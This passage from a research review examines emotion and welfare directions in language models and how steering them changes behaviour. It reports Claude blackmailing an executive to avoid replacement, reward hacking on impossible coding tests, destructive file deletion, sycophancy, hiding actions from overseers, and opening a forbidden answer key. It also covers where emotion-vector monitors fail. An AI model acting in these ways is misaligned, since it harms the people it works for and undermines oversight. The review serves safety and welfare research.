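Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic's report analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoder features such as "avoiding suspicion", but gives no emotion readings. If those features are strongly active while the emotion readings stay flat, monitoring emotion vectors would miss this kind of behaviour. Peiris also suggests checking whether features linked to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector when the model fails at a task. We could conclude little from the order, because an appraisal should come before the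 emotion it produces.

A more direct test would use stories that separate desperation from a lack of options. Researchers could write about calm characters who have run out of options and desperate characters who still have plenty, extract a direction for each property, and then steer the model with each direction after removing its overlap with the other.

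## How steering emotion vectors changes behaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect what Claude does or only track the tone of a text and influence its choice of words. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four settings: choices between activities, a blackmail scenario, impossible coding tasks, and conversations with users who hold unlikely beliefs.

### Choices between activities

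The first experiment used 64 activities, some appealing and some harmful. For each of 4,032 ordered pairs, the researchers asked Claude which activity it would prefer and compared its scores for the answers "A" and "B". They used these comparisons to calculate an Elo score for each activity, like the ratings given to chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

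The "blissful" vector's reading at the words describing each activity had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity's Elo score, and the "hostile" vector's reading had a correlation of −0.74.

One experiment tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices by steering on the descriptions of half the activities, but not the other half, and repeating the comparisons. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with its rival would win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted preferences before steering. The correlation was similar in the base model (0.87), so this link between emotion and preference probably comes from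 pretraining.

However, the steering strength was 0.5 (half the residual stream's usual length), ten times the strength that was enough to change behaviour in later experiments. When the researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, steering with the "blissful" vector at 0.3 made it call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some of the rise in Elo scores may therefore come from Claude misreading the activity rather than liking it more.

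Valence explains these results fairly well. The more positive a language model rated an emotion, the more strongly that emotion's reading tended to predict preference, with a correlation of 0.76.

### Blackmail and impossible tests

In the blackmail scenario, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. The emails reveal that another AI system will soon replace Alex, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version is so aware of being tested that it doesn't blackmail anyone in this scenario.

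The coding tasks have tests that no honest solution can pass. In one task, Claude has to sum a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, which is too fast for Python's built-in function. But the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so a formula can compute their total. In one run, Claude wrote a function that checks only ten of the numbers before applying the formula. It passes the tests but would give wrong totals for many other lists. Passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

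| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Reward hacking, list-summing task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of the "calm" vector increased over the same range.

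Steering is unlikely to have changed behaviour through general damage to the model, because adding and subtracting each vector had opposite effects, and weak steering was enough. The blackmail figures are a less certain measure of how common the behaviour is, because the paper gives the 22% for one scenario, while a summary of the work by Sofroniew and colleagues gives it for a suite of scenarios. It is also unclear how steering affects blackmail, because the experiment used an earlier snapshot of the model. The final version doesn't blackmail because it recognises the test, so adding the "desperate" vector might increase blackmail partly by making the earlier snapshot less likely to suspect a test.

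The same pattern appeared without steering. The researchers wrote six versions of the blackmail prompt and ran each 50 times. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" and lower "calm" readings, even before Claude began its reply. But six prompts is a very small sample, and a more threatening prompt could raise both the "desperate" reading and the rate of blackmail without one causing the other.

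Steering with "desperate" sometimes changed Claude's behaviour without making its text sound emotional. In the list-summing task, Claude reasoned calmly about arithmetic sequences and then cheated. Subtracting "calm" produced just as much cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The composed transcript is hard to explain if steering only makes emotional words more likely, and someone who read only the text might not notice what was driving the behaviour. In the blackmail transcripts, however, "desperate" made Claude's reasoning visibly frantic.

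### Sycophancy and harshness

In the fourth experiment, users made unlikely claims, such as that their paintings predict the future. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting any of these made it less sycophantic but harsher (needlessly critical or negative). Adding the "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" vector also made it harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

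Without steering, Claude politely told the painter that coincidence was the most likely explanation. Adding the "loving" vector at strength 0.1 made it encourage the painter to stop fearing "your gift". Subtracting "loving" made it reject the claim more bluntly, and subtracting "calm" made it swear and tell the painter in capital letters to see a psychiatrist.

The unsteered reply was both honest and kind, so a model doesn't have to give up one to get the other. Steering with these particular vectors, however, seems to change warmth and agreement together. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree warmly, as a trusted adviser would.

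Sun and colleagues found that lowering arousal in Llama reduced agreement with users, but steering Claude towards "calm", a low-arousal emotion, increased sycophancy. The two studies measured different things (multiple-choice opinions and free conversation), but a developer still couldn't assume that calming a model always has the same effect on sycophancy.

### Where valence fails as an explanation

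Steering with the "happy" vector and steering with the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail. If negative valence caused misbehaviour, "sad" should have increased it. Blackmail takes planning, so any kind of disturbance might make it less common. Steering with random vectors of the same length would help to test this.

Steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, and then the rate fell. At 0.1, Claude wrote so angrily that it told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. The researchers didn't count this as blackmail, so the decline doesn't mean Claude behaved better. Strongly subtracting the "calm" vector often had the same result.

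Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Claude wrote confidently and showed few moral reservations, whereas without steering it usually expressed some ethical concern even when it blackmailed someone. Nervousness is unpleasant, but it may also accompany hesitation before a risky act.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of this later model, examines destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before such an action and let an earlier version of the model continue. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while adding negative emotion vectors did the reverse. Without steering, higher readings on positive emotion vectors also tended to precede destructive actions.

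This seems to conflict with the finding that "calm" reduces cheating in Sonnet 4.5, but the two kinds of misbehaviour may have different causes. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions make the model more likely to act immediately, while negative ones make it more likely to reason before acting. More reasoning would help a model identify the risk of deleting a file. In an impossible coding task, the model has plenty of time to reason and may use it to find a way to cheat. No experiment has tested this explanation by steering one model with the same vectors on both kinds of task.

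The link between valence and preference did not reappear in the same form when Anthropic had four Claude models choose among 3,600 mostly everyday tasks. Preference correlated with arousal in all four models (0.35 to 0.43), but its correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. "Alarmed" was among the emotions that best predicted Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences. Anthropic took the readings at the token just before the reply instead of on the description of the activity, and at that token emotion vectors mostly reflect the coming reply. The models liked high-stakes tasks, such as helping a worried owner understand a dog's blood test, so the reply to a preferred task could well be urgent.

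### A small model that cheats more when "calm and confident"

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a single researcher's follow-up on Gemma-2-2B, reports what looks like the opposite of the Claude result. The model is on the last of eight attempts at an impossible coding test and faces shutdown if it fails. Each scenario offers a different way to cheat, such as setting a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified. The researcher steered with "calm" alone or with "calm" and "confident" together, at a strength of 0.15, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 50 replies per condition.

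| Way to cheat | No steering | "Calm" added | "Calm and confident" added | "Calm and confident" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a "verified" variable | 26% | 22% | 44% | 4% |
| Copy a stored answer | 46% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| Send a false result to a website | 56% | 55% | 43% | not tested |

The increase from 26% to 44% occurred only in the first scenario. In the second, adding and subtracting the mixed vector both nearly eliminated cheating, as a general disturbance might.

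With 50 replies per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0 to 36 percentage points. The difference between 4% cheating with the mixed vector subtracted and 44% with it added is too large to be sampling noise, so the vector probably affects cheating in this scenario. However, most of the evidence comes from the fall when the researcher subtracted the vector. An earlier run with a somewhat different setup gave 28% instead of 44%.

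A bigger problem is that the judge models, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed only moderately on which replies were cheating, with a kappa of 0.44 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When a later experiment in the same post repeated the first scenario with both judges, "calm and confident" steering lowered cheating from 80% to 53% by Sonnet's labels but raised it from 33% to 57% by Opus's. Because the direction of the effect depended on the judge, the original increase is weak evidence against the Claude result.

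The mix of "calm" and "confident" could also explain part of the difference. "Calm" alone slightly lowered cheating in the first scenario, as in Claude, and adding "confident" resembles subtracting "nervous", which made Claude blackmail more. But the two Gemma vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.88, so an equal mix would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with "calm" alone. Such a small change in direction is unlikely to account for the gap between 22% and 44%. If the researcher added both vectors at full strength, the mixed vector would also have been nearly twice as long as "calm" alone.

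Gemma-2-2B is a very small model, and it may represent the scenario too crudely for us to infer much about Claude from its behaviour. But its size can't fully explain why positive emotions had bad effects, since "peaceful" and "relaxed" also made Mythos Preview more destructive. The post has had little scrutiny. The researcher submitted it to the forum LessWrong, which automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models.

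The study's other steering result bears on whether emotion vectors really represent situations. The researcher made a direction from stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation, and removed its overlap with "calm". In most of the conditions tested, cheating was 14 to 52 percentage points higher when this direction was added than when it was subtracted, a more consistent effect than the emotion vectors had. Only Sonnet judged these replies, so the figures have the same weakness. Still, they suggest that a model's representation of whether it has permission to act can influence cheating at least as much as an emotion can.

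### How post-training changed Claude's emotion readings

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion readings were broadly similar before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some readings taken just before the reply did shift consistently. "Brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" rose the most, by 0.03 to 0.04 in cosine similarity, while "spiteful", "playful" and "exuberant" fell by about 0.03. Both groups include positive and negative emotions, but most of those that fell are high in arousal.

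The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have shifted Claude's tone in general. For example, when asked about its possible retirement, the base model said it had no fears about its own existence, while the final model wrote that, if it has something like continuous experience, there is "something unsettling about obsolescence".

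Post-training hardly changed readings for the two vectors that most affected cheating, with "desperate" falling by 0.006 and "calm" rising by 0.004. This comparison used conversations, not failing code, so post-training may still have changed how strongly failure activates "desperate". But the comparison gives no evidence that post-training made Claude safer by making it calmer. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos Preview's emotion readings on coding transcripts were mostly similar before and after post-training, whereas readings for traits such as careful thinking increased.

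### Distress in Gemma after repeated rejection

Post-training can also make a model more emotional. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration, where 5 or more means strong negative emotion. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma-3-27B had reached that level, and some of its replies had deteriorated into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also showed distress, but fewer than 1% of conversations with any other developer's model scored 5 or more.

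The researchers compared base and chat models by having both continue the same partly written replies. Base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed roughly similar levels of frustration. From a neutral start, Gemma's chat model showed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. The researchers couldn't identify the cause because they had no access to Gemma's training data.

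Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, fixed most of the problem. The training used 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, with one calm and one frustrated reply in each pair. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including ones without puzzles, and performance on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks did not drop. Ordinary training on calm replies didn't help. Preference training was less effective at ending distress than at preventing it. When the trained model had to continue a reply that was already very distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

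Claude could cheat under "desperate" steering while writing calmly, so a calmer Gemma might only have learned to hide its frustration. Soligo and colleagues report two results that suggest otherwise. First, training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer, while training only layers from 40 onwards did not work, so the change has to happen well before the model chooses its words. Second, emotion measured in the middle layers fell, even when the trained model read highly frustrated replies. But this measure uses the words that those layers promote, so it could miss an internal state that no longer affects vocabulary. Measuring the original and trained Gemma with emotion vectors made from stories would be a useful further check.

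### Emotion probes in system cards

Anthropic now uses emotion vectors in its own model testing. For the Mythos Preview system card, it asked the models 450 questions about their circumstances, such as how they felt about a conversation ending, and took readings just before each reply. In most earlier Claude models, the readings were about as sad as those for messages from distressed users, but in Mythos Preview they were clearly less sad. Rewording 90 of the questions in positive terms made little difference.

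The card also checks whether the model represents emotions that it doesn't express. Another model judged the emotion in each reply, and its scores correlated only weakly with the vector readings (0.18 to 0.46). This could mean that some emotions go unexpressed, but noisy readings would also produce low correlations. The clearest mismatches came from replies that described an emotion without expressing it, such as one about "something that functions like resistance". A vector for an emotion concept should respond to a description of that emotion, so these cases aren't good evidence of hidden emotions.

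The readings are easier to interpret when the model keeps failing. In one transcript, a tool returned no output 847 times in a row. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. The model also wrote code comments about getting desperate, so a reader could have seen much of this in the text. In rare cases during training, the model repeatedly tried to write one word and produced another. "Stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first mistake and returned to normal once the model recovered.

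Sofroniew and colleagues propose using emotion vectors as an early warning of misbehaviour. A monitor for desperation might have caught some of Sonnet 4.5's cheating, but it would probably miss Mythos Preview's destructive actions, which tended to follow readings of positive emotions. Developers would need to learn which emotions precede each kind of misbehaviour in each model.

Welfare readings from newer models have a different weakness. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, starting the prompt by saying that the questions came from Anthropic's model welfare team raised the readings for joy and tranquillity and lowered those for sadness and fear. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the results for that later model were broadly similar to those of other recent models, but suspects that Opus 5 is simply better at giving the right answers to test questions. Emotion vectors can't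 easily test this suspicion, because a model that had learned to answer welfare questions contentedly would also produce contented readings just before its replies.

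## A success-failure direction found through maze training

Emotion vectors come from stories about emotions, so they can pick up anything that usually accompanies an emotion in human writing. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov avoided such text by training language models in a maze of neutral symbols. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded choices more likely and punished ones less likely. They then extracted one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves, and tested both on tasks unrelated to mazes.

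### The maze and its controls

The tiles are emoji of office items. In one version, a ruler brings a reward, a card index brings a penalty, and a receipt is ordinary floor. The paper calls these tiles Gold, Mold and Path. In *functional-wellbeing*, Africa's replication of the experiment, Gold is worth +20 points, Mold −10, and each step on Path −0.1. At every turn the model chooses north, south, east or west.

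The training algorithm, Dr.GRPO, has the model attempt the same maze many times and compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = points for this attempt − average points in the group

The model becomes more likely to repeat the moves of an attempt with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat those of an attempt with a negative one. An attempt that loses points still counts as a success if it does better than the group average. If the group averages −30, an attempt that loses only 5 points has an advantage of +25. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training, and its better run went from about −40 points per attempt to −4.4.

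The neutral symbols matter because a direction that separated coins from skulls would contain "good" and "bad" before the maze training. The same problem affects experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Human writing already links insecure code with wrongdoing, so the model could have learned the link from that writing.

Using dull emoji doesn't fully rule out effects from the emoji's own meanings, since a ruler may suggest precision or correctness. Han and colleagues therefore also trained models with the rewards swapped between the emoji. If a vector mostly represented "ruler", its effects would have stayed with the ruler after the swap, but they followed the reward.

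The results also held across model sizes, model families and reinforcement learning algorithms, and whether training changed all of the model's weights or only a small added set (LoRA). They largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, which weakens the paper's emphasis on reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example moves and receives no points, so the direction may reflect which moves the model has learned to make and avoid, however it learned them.

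### How opposite the two vectors are

To extract the vectors, Han and colleagues used maze runs whose last step reaches one of the three kinds of tile. Write G, M and P for the average activations on runs that end at Gold, Mold and Path. Then

v(Gold) = G − (M + P)/2

v(Mold) = M − (G + P)/2

Li and colleagues report that after training, the two vectors are nearly opposite at the layer where they differ most, with a cosine similarity of −0.947, but the average over all layers is only −0.21.

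The formula makes a negative cosine likely. If the researchers had left out Path, v(Gold) would be G − M and v(Mold) would be M − G, with a cosine of exactly −1 whatever the model had learned. Including Path prevents that, but G and M still each have opposite signs in the two vectors. If the three averages were equally far apart, so that Gold and Mold were no more opposed to each other than either is to Path, the two vectors would meet at 120°, a cosine of −0.5. The baseline for the cosine of −0.947 is therefore −0.5 rather than zero.

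When a reader raised the pooling with Han, one suggestion was to centre all three averages on their common mean. That can't help, because it makes each vector a third shorter without changing its direction. Han replied with a better check, which measures Gold and Mold against Path alone, as G − P and M − P. An equilateral triangle would give a cosine of +0.5, so a negative cosine means that Path lies somewhere between Gold and Mold. Han reports that the vectors still point in opposite directions, and describes the three averages as more of a triangle than a straight line.

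Africa and Li and colleagues have both repeated the maze training:

| Run | Cosine of the Gold and Mold vectors | Measured as |
|---|---|---|
| Original result | −0.947 | lowest layer |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B before training | −0.573 | lowest layer |
| Li and colleagues, settings from the paper's appendix | −0.694 | lowest layer |
| Li and colleagues, settings from the released code | −0.948 | lowest layer |
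| Africa, Qwen3-4B | −0.54 | average of late layers |
| Africa, Qwen3-14B early in training | +0.15 | average of late layers |
| Africa, Qwen3-14B later in training | −0.86 | average of late layers |
| Africa, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | average of late layers |

Africa warns against using the layer with the lowest cosine. In early layers the cosine is strongly negative for every model because Gold and Mold are different emoji. This agrees with the triangle, since three unrelated symbols would give about −0.5 without any training. But in Li and colleagues' runs the lowest value was at layer 35, the end of the model, so the emoji's identity in early layers can't explain that value.

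Africa counts a cosine of −0.54 in Qwen3-4B as a successful replication, but three equally different kinds of tile would produce about −0.5. If Path is equally far from Gold and Mold, measuring both against Path would turn −0.54 into roughly +0.46. The Qwen3-14B result is much stronger, because −0.86 is well below −0.5 and the same model had a positive cosine earlier in training. A positive value means Gold and Mold resemble each other more than they resemble Path, perhaps because the model at first represents both as unusual tiles.

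The Llama model never mastered the maze, and Africa suggests that the axis appears only in models that master it. One run on each of three models isn't enough to separate the effect of mastery from the effects of model size and family, but Li and colleagues' runs also fit this suggestion. In the run with the released settings, the cosine fell as the model's score rose, and levelled off at about −0.95 halfway through. The run with the appendix's settings, which used 8 prompts per training step instead of 64, ended with a worse score (−19.7) and a less negative cosine.

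Any model that has learned to approach one tile and avoid another probably represents the two tiles in somewhat opposite ways. The geometry alone is therefore weak evidence about welfare, and the case for a general success-failure direction depends on the vectors' effects outside the maze.

### Effects outside the maze

Under the logit lens, the Mold vector promotes words about failure and impossibility, although the maze contains only emoji and directions. Han and colleagues also projected emotion vectors onto the axis from the trained models, and found that positive and negative emotions separated clearly. The emotions hardly separated on an axis extracted the same way before training.

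The researchers then steered models with the vectors on four kinds of task. Adding the Mold vector made models describe their own state more negatively. It lowered their confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it made them backtrack in their reasoning to a degree the paper calls pathological. It also made them refuse more of the harmless requests in OR-Bench. The Gold vector had the opposite effects.

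It is hard to explain opposite effects from opposite vectors as general damage to the model. But some of these effects could occur because the vectors make certain words more likely. Sun and colleagues proposed this explanation for refusal, and it could apply here because doubt and backtracking also have typical phrases.

The tracking results avoid this problem because they involve no steering. Han and colleagues measured activations as models answered mathematics and MMLU questions. Correct answers had higher readings on the Gold vector than incorrect ones, and lower readings on the Mold vector.

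Models are usually more confident when they are right, so a direction for confidence would show the same difference. To control for this, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared correct with incorrect answers inside each bin. Suppose one bin holds answers with 80% to 90% confidence. If the axis measured only confidence, the correct and incorrect answers in that bin should have about the same reading. The researchers instead found a difference between correct and incorrect answers across the bins.

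The control isn't perfect. Correct answers in such a bin may have probabilities closer to 90% and incorrect ones closer to 80%, so even a pure confidence direction would show a small difference between them. Output probabilities are also only one measure of a model's confidence. The axis could follow an internal estimate of being right that the probabilities don't fully reflect, and whether to call that estimate confidence or success is partly a matter of definition.

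Correct answers also cover only a narrow range of successes. Han acknowledges that the paper doesn't test the axis on a very broad range of other material. At the time, Han didn't know whether the reading follows the total points of a maze run or only its last tile. Asking the trained models what they thought of the Gold emoji gave unclear results, and Han doubts that they like it outside the maze.

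### Whether the axis existed before training

The paper's main claim is that maze training uses an axis the model already has instead of creating a new one. Han and colleagues took the vectors from a trained model and added them to the version of the model from before maze training. The vectors still affected sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal, and still tracked correct answers. The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, so neither maze training nor training as an assistant is necessary for them.

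This is good evidence for at least part of the claim. If maze training had created the direction, the later layers of the untrained model should respond to it much as they do to a random direction, not with doubt and refusals. The direction also didn't respond to maze outcomes in untrained models, which suggests that it contains little about the maze or the emoji. Before training, then, the model has the direction but doesn't yet connect the card index and ruler emoji to it.

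The direction's effects in the untrained model don't prove that all of it existed before maze training. The direction could be the sum of an old representation of failure and something new, and the old part alone could produce those effects. Han acknowledges that functional welfare might be only one component of the direction that reward acts on.

The experiment also leaves open whether the untrained model uses the direction. Li and colleagues tested this with a direction they extracted from a smaller maze, in which a wind forces the model onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, a message announces the outcome some turns in advance. In Qwen3-4B, announcing the bad outcome changed about 41% of the moves before the wind arrived. When the researchers left out the announcement and added only the shift it causes along the direction, 3.8% of moves changed, compared with at most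 1% for random directions of the same length.

Removing the direction barely reduced the difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements (from 0.313 to 0.303, where 0 means that the moves were the same). So steering the untrained model along the direction affects its behavior, but the model mostly relies on other information to choose its moves.

After maze training, removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference in behaviour by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The direction also supplied 38% of what Li and colleagues' regression could explain about the points still to come, up from 3%. This is what we would expect if training "recruited" the direction, making the model depend on something it already had but hardly used. However, the result comes from one training run, and the two directions aren't the same as the functional welfare axis, although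 Li and colleagues trained the model with Han and colleagues' code.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence from Abdullah and colleagues, who found that even before maze training, the axis makes up a small but reliable share of what a model can put into words, and that the training increases this share. Jiang and colleagues extracted the value axis from a guessing game without any training, which is also consistent with the direction existing before maze training.

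### The same outcome with a different history

If a direction measured how good an outcome is, two runs with the same known outcome should give the same reading. To test this, Li and colleagues told the model its score change immediately after the wind in every run, so the only remaining difference was whether an announcement had come earlier.

The form of the message made little difference. A direction fitted on messages with a number ("+15") worked nearly as well on messages in words. For the announcements, they used

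retained share = (AUROC on the new runs − 0.5) / (AUROC on the original kind of run − 0.5)

where an AUROC of 0.5 is chance. In Qwen3-4B, a direction fitted on announced runs scored 0.83 on other announced runs but only 0.58 on unannounced ones. That gives 0.08 / 0.33, so it retained 24% of its advantage over chance. The other three untrained models retained 30% to 55%, and Qwen3-4B after maze training retained 40%.

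The direction may partly record the earlier announcement, which would be a confound. Or it may represent something closer to welfare in the everyday sense, since people also react differently to bad news they expected. Li and colleagues note that their results are evidence only against the view that the reading depends on the outcome alone. Under either explanation, the result is a problem for a monitor, because the reading after a failure could differ considerably depending on whether the model had been warned.

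Han and colleagues' own extraction method did better in this test. It retained 75% after maze training and 22% before training when read at the token just before the model's move, but it didn't transfer at all when read at the move itself.

### What functional welfare means

Han and colleagues explicitly make no claim about any experience of welfare. By "welfare" they mean how well or badly things are going for a system's goals, and they use "functional" to limit the claim to behaviour. At the negative end of the axis, a model behaves as if things were going badly. The experiments don't address whether anything is bad for the model.

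Other papers define functional welfare differently. Jhaveri and colleagues note that Ren and colleagues use the term for any behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with moral status, such as a person or an animal. By that definition, a model that complains has low functional welfare even if its task is going well, whereas under Han and colleagues' definition a model that is failing has low functional welfare even if it shows no sign of distress. Jhaveri and colleagues combine the two definitions, using the term for welfare-like behaviours and dispositions that vary with the model's representation of how well it is doing relative to its goals.

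All of these definitions require some account of the model's goals, and the maze is unusual in supplying one. On MMLU, Han and colleagues have to assume that the model's goal is to answer correctly. This is reasonable, but it means that success and truth coincide in the test. A useful comparison would be to instruct the model to answer wrongly. A false answer would then be a success, so it should raise the reading on a direction for goal achievement.

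### Adjusting the measure and the model

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection to the word "welfare". In *Position*, they argue that current measures of AI welfare have no credible way of tracking the truth, because people can adjust both the model and the measure. A developer can train a model to express more or less distress, or steer its activations until it passes a test. A researcher can also choose the measure according to whether they want the model to pass. This is much harder with people, who can lie on a questionnaire but can't also change their stress hormones and brain activity to match the lie.

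Xiao and colleagues add that a faulty welfare test may have no observable consequences, whereas errors in other measures are eventually exposed, as when a faulty safety test leads to injury or financial loss. They don't think interpretability evidence solves this problem, since training shapes a model's activations as well as its behaviour. The steering experiments on the functional welfare axis illustrate their point, because adding one vector changes a model's self-reports, confidence and refusals at once.

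Jhaveri and colleagues reply that the objection has less force against *functional* welfare, a concept that is useful only if it helps predict behaviour. If training removes one sign of distress and leaves the others unchanged, the model had no such state to begin with. If training changes all the signs together, it has changed the model's functional welfare, which doesn't show that the measure is empty. They propose three tests: several measures should agree, the state should predict behaviour in new settings, and a model trained to have higher functional welfare should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation.

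They applied the tests to Gemma 3 27B, a model known to become frustrated when users reject its answers, and used a replication of the functional welfare axis as one of the measures. Rejection moved every measure, including the axis, towards distress, but the worst setting depended on the measure. Ordinary requests were worst by judged frustration and the axis, while the model's own reports were most negative with an argumentative user. After seven rejections, the model broke rules in 65% of trials, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Probes for frustration and desperation predicted the rule-breaking, but steering towards desperation didn't increase it.

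Jhaveri and colleagues count this as a partial pass on the first two tests. Rule-breaking does provide the kind of outside check that Xiao and colleagues say is missing. But the reply works by giving up any claim that the measures show what is good or bad for the model itself, which is the claim Xiao and colleagues were attacking.

### Raising the axis without hiding failure

If low readings go with refusals, self-doubt and rule-breaking, a developer might want to raise them. *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* warns that the axis also tracks whether the model is succeeding. Suppose a developer trains a model so that its activations on failed tasks resemble those on successful ones. The reading would rise, and the model would probably sound happier and refuse less, but it might also stop recognizing when it has failed. Steering towards Gold could similarly give the model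 a false signal that it has solved a problem.

The post therefore argues that an intervention should both move several signs of welfare together and leave the model able to notice its own failures. It predicts that these requirements will conflict, and suggests that the most promising compromise is to train on synthetic documents that present failure as something to learn from.

Jhaveri and colleagues have since tried something close to this on Gemma, along with other kinds of training. To test whether the model could still notice failure, they gave it partly finished mathematics solutions containing a wrong step and checked whether it corrected the step. Training on the documents about failure lowered its frustration, but the model corrected wrong steps 23 percentage points less often and flagged 21% of correct solutions as wrong, compared with 10% for the original model. Training the model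 to have a joyful character lowered the rise in frustration by 2.1 points on a ten-point scale, but the model went from catching about 41% of planted errors to catching 25%.

The best result came from training the model on its own correct solutions, narrated calmly, and on examples in which it found and fixed an error. This training made the rise in frustration 1.8 points smaller, and the model repaired wrong steps 3 to 6 percentage points more often than before. Without the error-fixing examples, it repaired them slightly less often. So a model can become calmer without getting worse at noticing mistakes, but it may need explicit practice.

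Some of the conflict remained, because the only two methods that reduced the extra rule-breaking after rejection, the joyful character and the documents about failure, were also the two that damaged error correction. Each method was tested in a single training run on one model. None of the methods raised the functional welfare axis directly, so the effect of steering towards Gold on a model's ability to notice its own failures is still untested.

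## The value axis, found without training the model

Maze training changes the model researchers want to study. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by putting rewards into the text of a conversation and recording Qwen3-8B's activations as it processed that text. They named the resulting direction the value axis, after the value function in reinforcement learning.

A value function gives the reward a system can expect from its current position onwards if it keeps acting as it usually does. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the coming rewards,

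V(s) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

where s is the current position, the average covers the ways events could unfold, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A chess player who is a queen ahead is in a high-value position, although the game isn't over. If the only reward is one point for eventual success and γ is 1, the value is just the probability of success. As *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains, developers often train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value. Jiang and colleagues looked for a similar estimate inside the model itself, and define value as the likelihood that its current strategy will achieve its goals.

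### A guessing game with a hidden rule

In the game, a player rewrites Wikipedia paragraphs to satisfy a rule it doesn't know, such as including a dash or mentioning a musical instrument. The only feedback is +1 or −1, and the player gets up to five attempts per paragraph. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these conversations, covering 50 rules, in the style of Qwen3-8B. Claude knew the rule, so the researchers could have the player discover it at a randomly chosen paragraph and satisfy it on the first attempt in every later paragraph.

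In the paper's example, the first paragraph is "The weather's nice today." The player tries the past tense and gets −1, then adds a dash and gets +1. The next paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich." The player reasons that the rule is to include a dash, and writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The axis comes from this paragraph, the first one after the discovery. The researchers take the average activation over the words after the dash and subtract the average over the words before it. Across all conversations,

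v = average over conversations of [(average h after the rule is met) − (average h before)]

They mostly use the axis from layer 21. The reading for a text is the average cosine similarity between v and the activation at each token.

On 25 new rules, the axis separated the "after" tokens from the earlier ones with an AUROC above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, so it isn't specific to dashes or musical instruments. But a direction that only tracked position could also pass this test, because the "after" tokens come later in the paragraph.

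The contrast also fits the definition of value poorly. The player has already worked out the rule when it writes "I just ate a sandwich", so its chance of success is high by then. Any doubt about whether the rule requires a dash is the same before and after the dash. The difference is that after the dash, the player has done what the rule requires.

The logit lens leaves unclear what the axis represents. The 30 words the axis promotes most include Chinese phrases for "figure out a way", "go further" and "bonus points", which the researchers describe as positive encouragement. But the top two mean "other problems" and "omission", and several others, such as "again", "also" and "next time", would fit late in almost any text.

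### Confidence, backtracking and code

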